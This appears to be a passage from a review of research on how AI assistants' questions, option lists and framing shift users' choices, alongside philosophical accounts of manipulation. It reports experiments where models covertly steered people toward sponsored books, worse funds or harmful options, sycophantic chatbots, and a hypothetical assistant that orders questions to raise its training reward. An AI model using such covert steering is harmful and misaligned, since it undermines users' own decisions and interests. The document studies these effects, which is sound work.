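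Most later systems still have the model write the questions but change how it selects one. One method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a language model judge several candidate questions and pick the one that would narrow down the user's intent most. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent that must find the "single most critical" piece of missing information and ask about it, offering two or three possible answers because more might seem complicated. This brings back a short list of answers, which the model now makes up for each question.

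### How deployed assistants ask

Coding agents also rely heavily on multiple choice. Google's *Ask User Tool* lets its agent, Gemini CLI, offer two to four options per question, the same as Claude Code. Gemini can also ask for free text or a yes-or-no answer, but multiple choice is the default. In Google's example, the agent asks which database to use. It describes PostgreSQL as a "powerful, open source" system and SQLite as a library that implements a database engine. Probably nobody meant to recommend PostgreSQL, but only its description contains praise.

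Other tools recommend an option openly. Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), the release notes for its code editor, describes agent questions with recommended answers "highlighted for quick decisions". Some agents have instructions to put their recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label. Labeling the recommendation is more candid than preselecting an option without comment, but putting it first also gives it an advantage.

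If the user does not answer, what happens next depends on the software. Claude Code can wait indefinitely, according to Anthropic. OpenClaw, another AI agent, waits up to 15 minutes and then continues with its best judgment, according to its documentation. The agent does not have to say in its question what it will do if the user doesn't answer.

Microsoft's tool also accepts free text, but many users may still pick from a bad list, much as people did with Schuman and Presser's card of job preferences.

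### When the user cannot answer yet

Sometimes the list is complete and the question is clear, but the user has no preference to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that agents should help people construct preferences as well as ask for them. They borrow a classification from the economics of information:

| Kind of feature | What the user needs in order to form a preference | Example |
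|---|---|---|
| Search | Only the question | The price of a sweater |
| Experience | Examples to look at | Whether a slogan on the front would look good |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

One person may have a preference about a feature that another person doesn't care about or needs help to judge. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, people could state a preference, say they did not care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation.

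The researchers then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers, each of whom had a particular item in mind but at first knew only a few of the features they wanted. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommended five items and the customer chose one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but customers chose the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation with it. The best result for any model in conversation was 56%, for clothes. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features. Newer models may do better.

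Many of the examples were also uninformative because the models described them using features the customer already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

An assistant sometimes has to explain the options before a user can answer its question, and the explanation can shape the answer. For example, an assistant might have two sentences to explain viscose and lyocell to a customer who has heard of neither. Lyocell will sound better if the assistant describes how the fabrics are made, because lyocell's makers recover and reuse most of their solvent, while viscose will usually sound better if it compares prices. After either explanation, a customer who chose would have a real preference and could give a good reason for it, but would have no earlier preference to check it against.

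The benchmark cannot detect this problem because each simulated customer has a fixed target item and, once the assistant explains a feature, prefers whatever the target has. If the target is made of viscose, the customer will prefer viscose even if the explanation praises lyocell. In the study with 25 people, the explanations could have influenced the answers, but the researchers counted any stated preference as a success and did not test whether a second explanation would change it.

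### Whether the questions change what people end up with

There is little direct evidence on whether clarifying questions shift what people finally ask for. Li and colleagues checked for such an effect by comparing people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had written a paragraph. They found no overall difference in how often the two groups later said yes to each test case.

That result is reassuring but limited. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic, so a gap of 20 percentage points on a single test case could have been due to chance. Shifts in opposite directions would also have cancelled out, and writing a paragraph may itself change people's views. A stronger test would be a split-ballot experiment that varies the wording of the assistant's own question and compares what users end up with under each version.

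*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after an assistant asks clarifying questions. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Each option came with a benefit and a drawback. Everyone received three responses during the study, two of which broke a stated requirement. One recommended a lock that suited people who wanted to install it themselves but would take two weeks to arrive.

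| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they did not trust the assistant more in general. Among them, 60% accepted a faulty response when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% did when it concerned another topic. An assistant could therefore make people less likely to notice a delivery problem by asking them about installation.

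Some of this may have happened because the responses followed people's answers and so suited them better. Zheng and colleagues cannot separate this effect from that of the questions themselves. People who had answered questions requested changes based on personal taste after 11% of responses, compared with 19% in the other group. Some of them presumably already had what they wanted, but they had also spent less time looking for anything to change.

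## Experiments on how far language models shift opinions and choices

Zheng and colleagues studied how carefully people check an assistant's response. Other experiments measure how far a language model can move what people think, buy or value. In most of them, the researchers told the model which side to favour, so the results show how well a model can steer people when asked to. A few test what happens when the model has no such instruction.

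### Suggesting words

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether an autocomplete tool could change writers' opinions by suggesting the next few words, which writers could ignore. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, some without help and others with an assistant whose suggestions argued for one side. People with the slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

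*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and says attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text.

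The content of the suggestions cannot explain the whole effect because, as Rahman, Sadek and Desai note in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did when people read them as fixed text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. Writers who work with an opinionated assistant spend less effort searching their memories for ideas and more effort judging the assistant's. This fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer survey questions from the few considerations that come to mind. Even a writer who rejects a suggestion has had to think about it, perhaps instead of something they would have remembered on their own.

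### Recommending products

A shopping assistant has more control than an autocomplete tool because it describes the options. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people discussed two products with an assistant built on GPT-4, then made a hypothetical purchase. The assistant was instructed to ask about their preferences and subtly steer them towards one product without lying.

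About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other way. When asked, 61% said they had noticed an attempt to influence them. The steering also worked on those who noticed, though less strongly than on the others.

The 36% figure is the combined effect of two opposite pushes. If both were equally strong, each would have changed the choices of about 18% of people compared with a neutral assistant. The comparison included no neutral assistant, so it cannot show whether the pushes were equal or how many people would have suspected an assistant that had no side.

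Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran an experiment closer to real shopping. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants believed they would receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

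| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, original descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with no label and the model told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

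A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. In the group that faced open persuasion without labels, 22.3% reported bias, and their guesses about which books the model was promoting were 80.1% accurate. The scores for the search page imply that about 12% of its users also reported bias, but only 24.4% of their guesses were right, which is little better than chance. Someone who reports bias may therefore just be suspicious.

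Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had been talked into choosing. Participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Those who had talked with a persuasive model kept theirs about as often as everyone else, which the researchers see as a sign of genuine conviction. But only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, so most people preferred a dollar to a book they had just picked from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had chosen to keep the book.

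### Giving advice with an aim

The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed choices with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying a product that did not exist and, in scenarios about emotional problems, blaming oneself. The 233 participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three assistants. One tried to help, another had a hidden aim, and the third had both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

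When the assistant had only the hidden aim, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of financial cases and 42.3% of emotional ones, compared with 28.3% and 12.8% with the helpful assistant. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the financial cases, a smaller difference.) Adding the list of tactics barely increased the number of harmful switches. A company would therefore not need expertise in psychology to build such an assistant, since an instruction to favour a product might be enough.

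Surprisingly, more than a quarter of financial decisions also got worse among users of the helpful assistant. The experiment did not include a group that received no advice, so it is hard to say whether the assistant confused these users or they would have changed their minds anyway.

Most participants called the assistants with hidden aims helpful. Without being asked about hidden aims, 13.2% of participants in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of one when the assistant didn't have the list of tactics, and 28.9% did when it had the list. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%.

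In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers, using real money. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units per period to put into a fund, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. After fees and before any market growth, an investor putting in 50 units would have (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units in the first fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 in the second. An investor putting in 100 units would do better in the second fund, with 91.2 units compared with 89.2 in the first. Because both funds track the same index, market returns don't change which one is better for a given investor.

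The researchers told each chatbot at random to promote the better or the worse fund, and paid human advisers a commission for selling one of the two. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who chose it after advice:

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
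| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Bad advice swayed even investors who could manage on their own. Among those who had put in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without help, but fewer than half did after either chatbot promoted the worse one.

### Talking without a side to promote

An assistant that consults its principal about a plan usually isn't instructed to push one answer. Rahman and colleagues tested whether discussing a problem with such an assistant still has an effect. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas in turn, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

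For the second dilemma only, three quarters of participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The remaining quarter read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

People who had talked to a model put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. All three models moved people in much the same direction. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had disappeared. Participants learned only at the end that the study was about changes in their values. How much they liked or trusted the model did not predict how much their values changed.

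The conversation may not have caused the shift by itself. People in the chat groups spent 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma, and the models were free to bring up considerations that the fixed text left out. The researchers did not score which course of action people advised, so it is unclear whether the shift in values changed anyone's recommendation. However, participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

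Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied its effect on 1,510 people across 30 kinds of decision, from sharing money with a stranger to forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the person's leaning.

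The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would widen. People also answered more accurately when a task had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and allow for it, while still learning from what the chatbot tells them. Such users would resemble the sceptical buyer in Milgrom's model, who discounts what a salesman chooses to reveal.

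The result is good news about sycophancy, but it is less informative about framing, because the researchers measured the gap between two groups, and a push that moved both groups equally would leave that gap unchanged. Suppose people who lean towards generosity would send a stranger $2 and the others would send 50 cents. If a chatbot's description of the choice adds 50 cents to every gift, the gap stays at $1.50. The measure could therefore miss a large effect from a model that favours one kind of answer for everybody, as the models in Rahman's study may have done.

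In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), researchers asked a representative sample of adults to write requests for advice on household spending and investing, passed these to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated what would happen if people followed the replies for life. Most people would save more and invest more broadly, moving closer to what economic theory recommends. Requests written by academics drew advice that was closer still. Recommended shareholdings also differed between men and women. The paper attributes two thirds of this difference to men and women writing different requests, and one third to the model knowing the person's gender. Like the Waterloo study of chatbots and existing policies, it measures what models advise, not whether people would follow the advice.

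### Warnings and labels

Three groups of researchers have tried to reduce language models' influence by telling people about it, with little success. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the biased autocomplete before they wrote and others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped."

In the bookshop experiment, a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. The drop was not statistically significant, but the experiment could not rule out a useful effect, because the standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The researchers also tested the labels on a separate group of people, at least two weeks after the unlabelled version.

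Even with the labels, people seem not to have understood what the model was doing. When Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment in full, the share who kept their book fell by about five points in the labelled group, as it did in the unlabelled groups. A reader can learn from a label that somebody paid for a book's position, but not that the model wrote a lukewarm description of every other book.

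Greubel and colleagues told one group of investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank, which would earn a bonus depending on the fund they chose. The warning did not change how persuasive the chatbot was. The investors did not know which fund paid the bonus, though they might have guessed from how strongly the chatbot recommended one. A more basic problem is that a warning gives people a reason to distrust the advice without telling them which fund is better, so an investor who cannot work out the fees has no other basis for choosing.

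Experience with chatbots may protect people better than a warning does. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least once a week were less inclined to drift towards their original leaning after talking to a flattering chatbot. But frequent users differ from other people in many ways, so experience may not be the cause. A slant towards one supplier would also be much harder to learn about than flattery, which shows up in almost every conversation.

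### Separating arguments from selection and framing

A model can influence people by arguing for an option, by choosing which facts and options they see, or by describing the same facts in different words. Most of the experiments in this section mix these three methods. An assistant that only asks questions makes few open arguments, so evidence about persuasion only partly applies to it.

The fund experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of argument. Investors could see both funds and both sets of fees, so the chatbot could not hide an option or a price. The share who chose the better fund still differed by more than 50 percentage points depending on which fund the chatbot promoted. The chatbot could influence the choice partly by emphasising one fee over the other, because each fund was cheaper on one of them. Greubel and colleagues found that chatbots and people gave clear recommendations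 at similar rates, and that the types of argument they used did not explain the chatbot's greater success. Transcripts that GPT-5 mini rated as more persuasive led to more sales, and differences in these ratings accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of those transcripts, so its ratings may be biased towards its own style.

The bookshop experiment gives the clearest evidence about order. When sponsored books were placed first with neutral descriptions, people chose them slightly more often than chance would predict. Nearly all of the steering came from what the persuasive model wrote. The model rarely made anything up, but it almost always praised sponsored books in superlatives, and its descriptions of them were on average 67 words longer than those of other books.

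Salvi and colleagues then checked which tactics best predicted that a person would choose a sponsored book. The two strongest were adding caveats to the rival books and describing them flatly, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader. On this evidence, the model steered people more by underselling the alternatives than by arguing for the sponsored book, and a person who reads only the praise for one option will not see that. An assistant could describe some options on a menu in the same flat, hedged way without recommending anything.

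The model chose its tactics in each conversation, however, so these are correlations. It might say less about other books because the reader has already shown interest in a sponsored one. To establish causation, researchers would have to assign the tactics at random, for instance by giving every book a description of the same length and varying only whether it mentions a drawback. They would also have to test an assistant that asks a question and lists the answers without giving advice, which none of these experiments did.

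### Choosing the comparison

The size of an effect depends on what the researchers compare it with. In the fund experiment, 35.2% of investors chose the better fund after the bank's chatbot had promoted the worse one. That was 54.8 percentage points lower than when the same chatbot promoted the better fund, and 28.5 points lower than with no advice. But it was only 13.6 points lower than when an ordinary person promoted the worse fund for a commission, and 3.2 points lower than when a financial adviser did. The chatbot may have done little more harm than a professional with the same incentive, because the 3.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Only 200 investors talked to financial advisers, and only about half of them heard the worse fund promoted.

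The experiments by Werner, Salvi, Sabour and their colleagues did not include human advisers, so they cannot show whether an AI steers people more than a shop assistant or a friend would. Even if an AI were no more persuasive, it might matter more because it can steer millions of people in the same direction at once.

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that research on chatbots often overlooks what people would turn to without them. In one of his examples, a study of sycophancy in *Science*, people who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to apologise than those who discussed one with a critical chatbot. But in one experiment the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable, whereas most people would otherwise have talked to a friend or partner, who might well have taken their side too. Tappin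 finds a similar pattern in political persuasion, where chatbots look very effective compared with no message, less so compared with a written text, and perhaps no better than a video advertisement.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. A chatbot they had made more sycophantic left people with opposite leanings further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but it had no detectable effect on the gap compared with no chatbot. A study with only the two chatbots would have shown that sycophancy divides people, but would have missed that neither chatbot left them more divided than having no chatbot.

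Tappin recommends finding out what people would do without a chatbot and using that as the comparison. This baseline is harder to establish for an assistant that carries out tasks, because without it, somebody would still have to make the choices it now puts to its user. A manager without an assistant might compare suppliers, ask a colleague, or renew the contract without thinking about it.

### Low stakes and short follow-ups

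People had little to lose in any of these experiments. The purchases in Werner's study and the decisions in Sabour's were hypothetical. The fund experiment paid real money, but at the growth rates it used, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than nine pence on average. A human adviser earned £2.50 for persuading them. With a pension at stake, people might check the fees more carefully, or they might rely on advice even more because the decision frightens them. There is some evidence that people act on chatbots' advice in serious matters. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

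Most of the researchers also measured the effect within minutes. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found was gone by the next task, which suggests that one neutral conversation does not change a person much. They contrast this with an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which a five-minute conversation with a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgments had an effect for two weeks. But even a brief shift can affect what an assistant does if it acts on its user's answer. If it asks whether to accept a job in another city and sends the acceptance straight away, the acceptance has gone out even if the user would have weighed things differently an hour later.

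The influence of repeated conversations could add up, or people could learn to discount it. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a model every day for five days. Some of the models had access to personal details about the user. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the model and how useful they found it more than access to those details did. All the participants talked to a model, and none of the models had a hidden aim, so the study cannot show whether a small daily push would eventually change what someone wants.

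## Criteria for telling manipulation from legitimate influence

An experiment can measure how far an assistant moves people without settling whether it was wrong to move them. An assistant that explains pension charges clearly will change some people's choices, and few would object. People who call an influence manipulation usually mean that it is illegitimate, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so, and legislators have written definitions of their own. The disagreement matters for an AI that asks questions, because it can steer people without lying or threatening. Three cases bring it out:

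- An optimised question: an assistant asks a manager how much disruption her team could cope with, and then whether to renew a contract or change supplier. Everything it says is true. It asks about disruption first because that order produced the most renewals in training, and renewals earned it higher scores.
- A well-meant default: an assistant sets up an employee's pension and preselects a contribution of 8%, because it expects that most people would otherwise save too little. It doesn't explain this.
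- A question without an aim: an assistant asks, "Do you want to keep your current supplier or switch?" Nobody tested the wording, and training rewarded neither answer. The assistant mentions keeping first out of habit, and a few more managers keep their supplier as a result.

### Influence that bypasses reason

On one account, manipulation changes what people do without going through their reasoning. The clearest example, a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking, is imaginary. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that if manipulation has to bypass reasoning completely, hardly anything qualifies. Guilt trips and exaggerated promises don't, because their targets still think before they act, as do the manager and the employee.

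A looser version counts any influence that works by non-rational means as manipulation, which is too broad. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may give smokers no new information, and a smart suit is poor evidence of how someone will behave after the interview, yet neither seems manipulative. The order, the default and the habit in the three cases would all count, since they change answers without giving anyone a reason. In the third case, putting "switch" first would count too if it also shifted answers, so the assistant might have no acceptable way to ask.

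Massimo Renzo takes a position between these two. He thinks that manipulators use people's reasoning while deliberately interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. But it is hard to say which reasons a person has. A manager may have one set of reasons given what she knows, another given all the facts, and a third if she considers her staff as well as her budget.

### Trickery

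Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something that matters less to the choice. The ideal for attention makes the account useful here, because an assistant can misdirect attention without saying anything untrue. Noggle judges influence by the manipulator's own view of the ideals, so an adviser who sincerely thinks disruption is the main issue can raise it first without manipulating anyone. Other philosophers apply an objective standard.

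Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives several counterexamples. A politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, only because those arguments win votes. Klenk thinks the politician manipulates the voters, even though they reason as they should. A husband who says "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself" need not be trying to distort his wife's beliefs or feelings. And a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where children will take it wants them to eat well and isn't trying to make them think badly.

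In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake. He argues that people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their better judgment. But pressure may not always work like that. A wife who eats a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself may be doing what she thinks best.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They list framing and anchoring among the possible methods. They consider nutrition labels acceptable because labels help people reflect. They think it plausible that putting healthy food at eye level is manipulative, though it may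 still be justified.

Many familiar kinds of manipulation are open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. His tactic is obvious, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the tactic and failed. They argue that once people know about an influence, it becomes one more thing to take into account.

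The steering experiments count against that reply. Some of Werner's shoppers noticed the steering and were still influenced by it, and warnings did little to reduce the effect of biased autocomplete.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a salesman's conduct stops being manipulative once a customer sees through it, although the salesman has done nothing differently. This requirement would also seem to make victims partly responsible for failing to notice, and to encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies. Under it, a company could stop "manipulating" managers by announcing that its assistant orders questions to encourage renewal. The publicity test is more demanding, since the company must also be able to defend the practice to the managers.

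### Indifference to people's reasons

Klenk's own account has two conditions. Someone acts manipulatively if they

- aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

This covers Janice's father, the insincere politician and the cafeteria manager, who all choose a method because it works. The cafeteria manager may care a great deal whether the children have reasons to eat salad, but doesn't choose the layout to show them those reasons. For Klenk, this makes the layout manipulative but not necessarily wrong. He suspects that manipulation is often permissible, for example when parents deal with small children.

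*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) extends the account to systems that may have no intentions. Klenk now calls the manipulator "indifferent" rather than "careless", which suggested laziness, and he looks for a function instead of an aim. A video recommender's function is to keep people watching, and it does not choose videos with the goal of revealing reasons. It can therefore manipulate even if nobody intended that.

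He acknowledges that the account could class too much generative AI as manipulative. Clarifying questions show that this risk is real. An assistant that selects questions by expected information gain bases its choice on what it will learn, not on what the manager will see. If getting an answer counts as affecting her, most of such an assistant's clarifying questions would be manipulative.

### Four dimensions for AI systems

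*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might use, and the problems with each, but does not settle on one definition.

An AI has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the AI's action, through the person's state of mind, to the AI's reward. The optimised question has such a path, because the order affects the answer and the answer affects the score. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained network with random settings could by chance behave very manipulatively without one.

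*Intent* separates systematic influence from accidents like that one. The researchers say that an AI intends a behaviour if one can understand the AI as planning how the behaviour serves some objective. One possible test is to change how the AI's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. For example, one could make asking about price first produce more renewals, then see whether the assistant starts asking about price first. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes ways to attribute intent to a system that may have none of its own, based on what its designers wanted, what the product is for, what the user intends, or which effects were foreseeable.

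*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that someone knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Janice is hard to place, because she knew what her father was doing and didn't welcome it, but could still have gone. Covertness is also hard to measure, since asking people whether an AI influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

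Judging *harm* requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. People's views change without any AI, sometimes for the worse, so researchers who estimate this "natural shift" have to decide whether it is a suitable baseline. For a recommender system, the alternative might be a random selection, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to judge whether the influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues reply that, under that definition, a program that puts maths exercises in an order that helps students learn would be manipulative, even if the students had asked for it.

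### What the accounts imply for the three cases

| Account | Optimised question | Well-meant default | Question without an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason completely | No | No | No |
| Works by non-rational means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery (1996 version) | Yes, if the assistant is trying to misdirect attention | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the assistant or its designers intend it | Probably, unless the assistant explains it | No |
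| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Only if getting an answer counts as affecting people |
| Four dimensions | Incentive and covertness, perhaps intent and harm | Intent, and covertness if unexplained | Perhaps harm |

The optimised question counts as manipulative on most of these accounts, though two of them depend on what the assistant or its designers intended. If training simply favoured one order, there may have been no attempt to misdirect anyone. Klenk's account avoids this difficulty because it depends only on what explains the choice of order.

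A form has to start somewhere, just as a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. But the fact that every form influences people does not by itself justify using that influence on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with an analogy. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The analogy is harsh on the pension assistant, which is trying to help the employee, but it shows that the designer needs a better defense of the default than that some influence is unavoidable.

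Few philosophers believe that manipulation is always wrong, since an interrogator might rightly manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, manipulation counts against an action, but good enough reasons can outweigh it.

The question without an aim escapes most of the accounts, although it could shift as many answers as the optimised one.

### Three proposals for a formal line

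Someone who wants to build an AI that never manipulates people needs a rule the AI can follow, even in the borderline cases that philosophers can tolerate. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviewed the proposals he could find and concluded that none solved his problem.

Max Harms suggested in 2024 comparing what a person values after the AI acts with what they would have valued had it done nothing, and penalising the AI for any difference. He offered this only as a stopgap, and acknowledged that it would discourage an AI from harmless acts such as discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only what people value for its own sake, so the AI could still tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plans but not their values. He does want to restrain an AI that warps someone's values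 through a series of true facts.

Harms's distinction helps with shops, but many elicitation questions fall between plans and values, such as how much disruption a lower price is worth. A manager who has never considered this may form a view only when an assistant asks, so any wording that gets her to think will change what she wants from what it would have been if the assistant had done nothing.

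Another option is to compare the person with an idealised copy who has unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI would be giving counsel if it moved the person towards the copy's conclusions, and manipulating them if it moved them away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result, since a person with infinite time to think might go mad. He also has no idea how to train an AI to have such an abstract goal. Another problem is that the test depends only on what the person ends up believing, so an AI could pass it while lying to them, as long as the lie brought them closer to the copy's conclusions.

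The third proposal is to forbid the AI from optimising for what the person ends up wanting. It could supply relevant information that might change the person's mind, but it could not select the information for that purpose. Byrnes finds this close to how people ordinarily think about manipulation. He objects that he wants future AIs to explain difficult and surprising truths, and nobody explains such things well without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices confusion and tries another explanation, which is optimising for the listener's beliefs, and changes in belief affect what people want. One reader added that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory would teach in the same way.

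This objection is weaker when the assistant only needs an answer. The assistant can try hard to ensure that the manager understands both contracts without preferring that she pick either one. The rule would exclude the optimised question and probably the pension default, but it would not address the assistant with a habit.

### Whether there is a line to find

Byrnes suspects that these attempts fail because the ordinary idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and regard the other person as his instrument. This assumes that a choice normally starts with the chooser and has no earlier causes, but every choice has them, including the chooser's biology and surroundings. The better an AI can predict how people will respond to what it might say, the less use it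 will have for the distinction between their own choices and those it caused.

He also thinks people choose the word partly to express approval or disapproval, saying "counsel" or "inspiration" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. A capable AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people might therefore keep influencing them and think of it as helpful advice. He currently guesses that manipulation has no precise definition, or at least none useful for aligning AI.

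The philosopher Shlomo Cohen also denies that there is a sharp boundary, but for different reasons. In a 2025 book he describes several features of manipulation, such as exploiting a psychological weakness, lacking transparency or having effects the person doesn't want. He argues that the more of these features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the more clearly it is manipulation.

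A concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. One reader of Byrnes's review agreed that the problem has no perfect solution, but thought it might be fairly easy to solve well enough. The reader argued that telling manipulation from help takes a judgment call, which people can make. The resulting future might not be the one people want most by any particular standard, but they could still like it very much.

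Byrnes considered training an AI on people's overall sense of which interactions are good. He worries that an AI with goals of its own could gradually shift the culture those judgments come from. He is writing about a hypothetical future AI whose motivation resembles a human brain's, and he expressly makes no claim about language models. For a present-day assistant, a company could ask people who have never used it to judge its questions.

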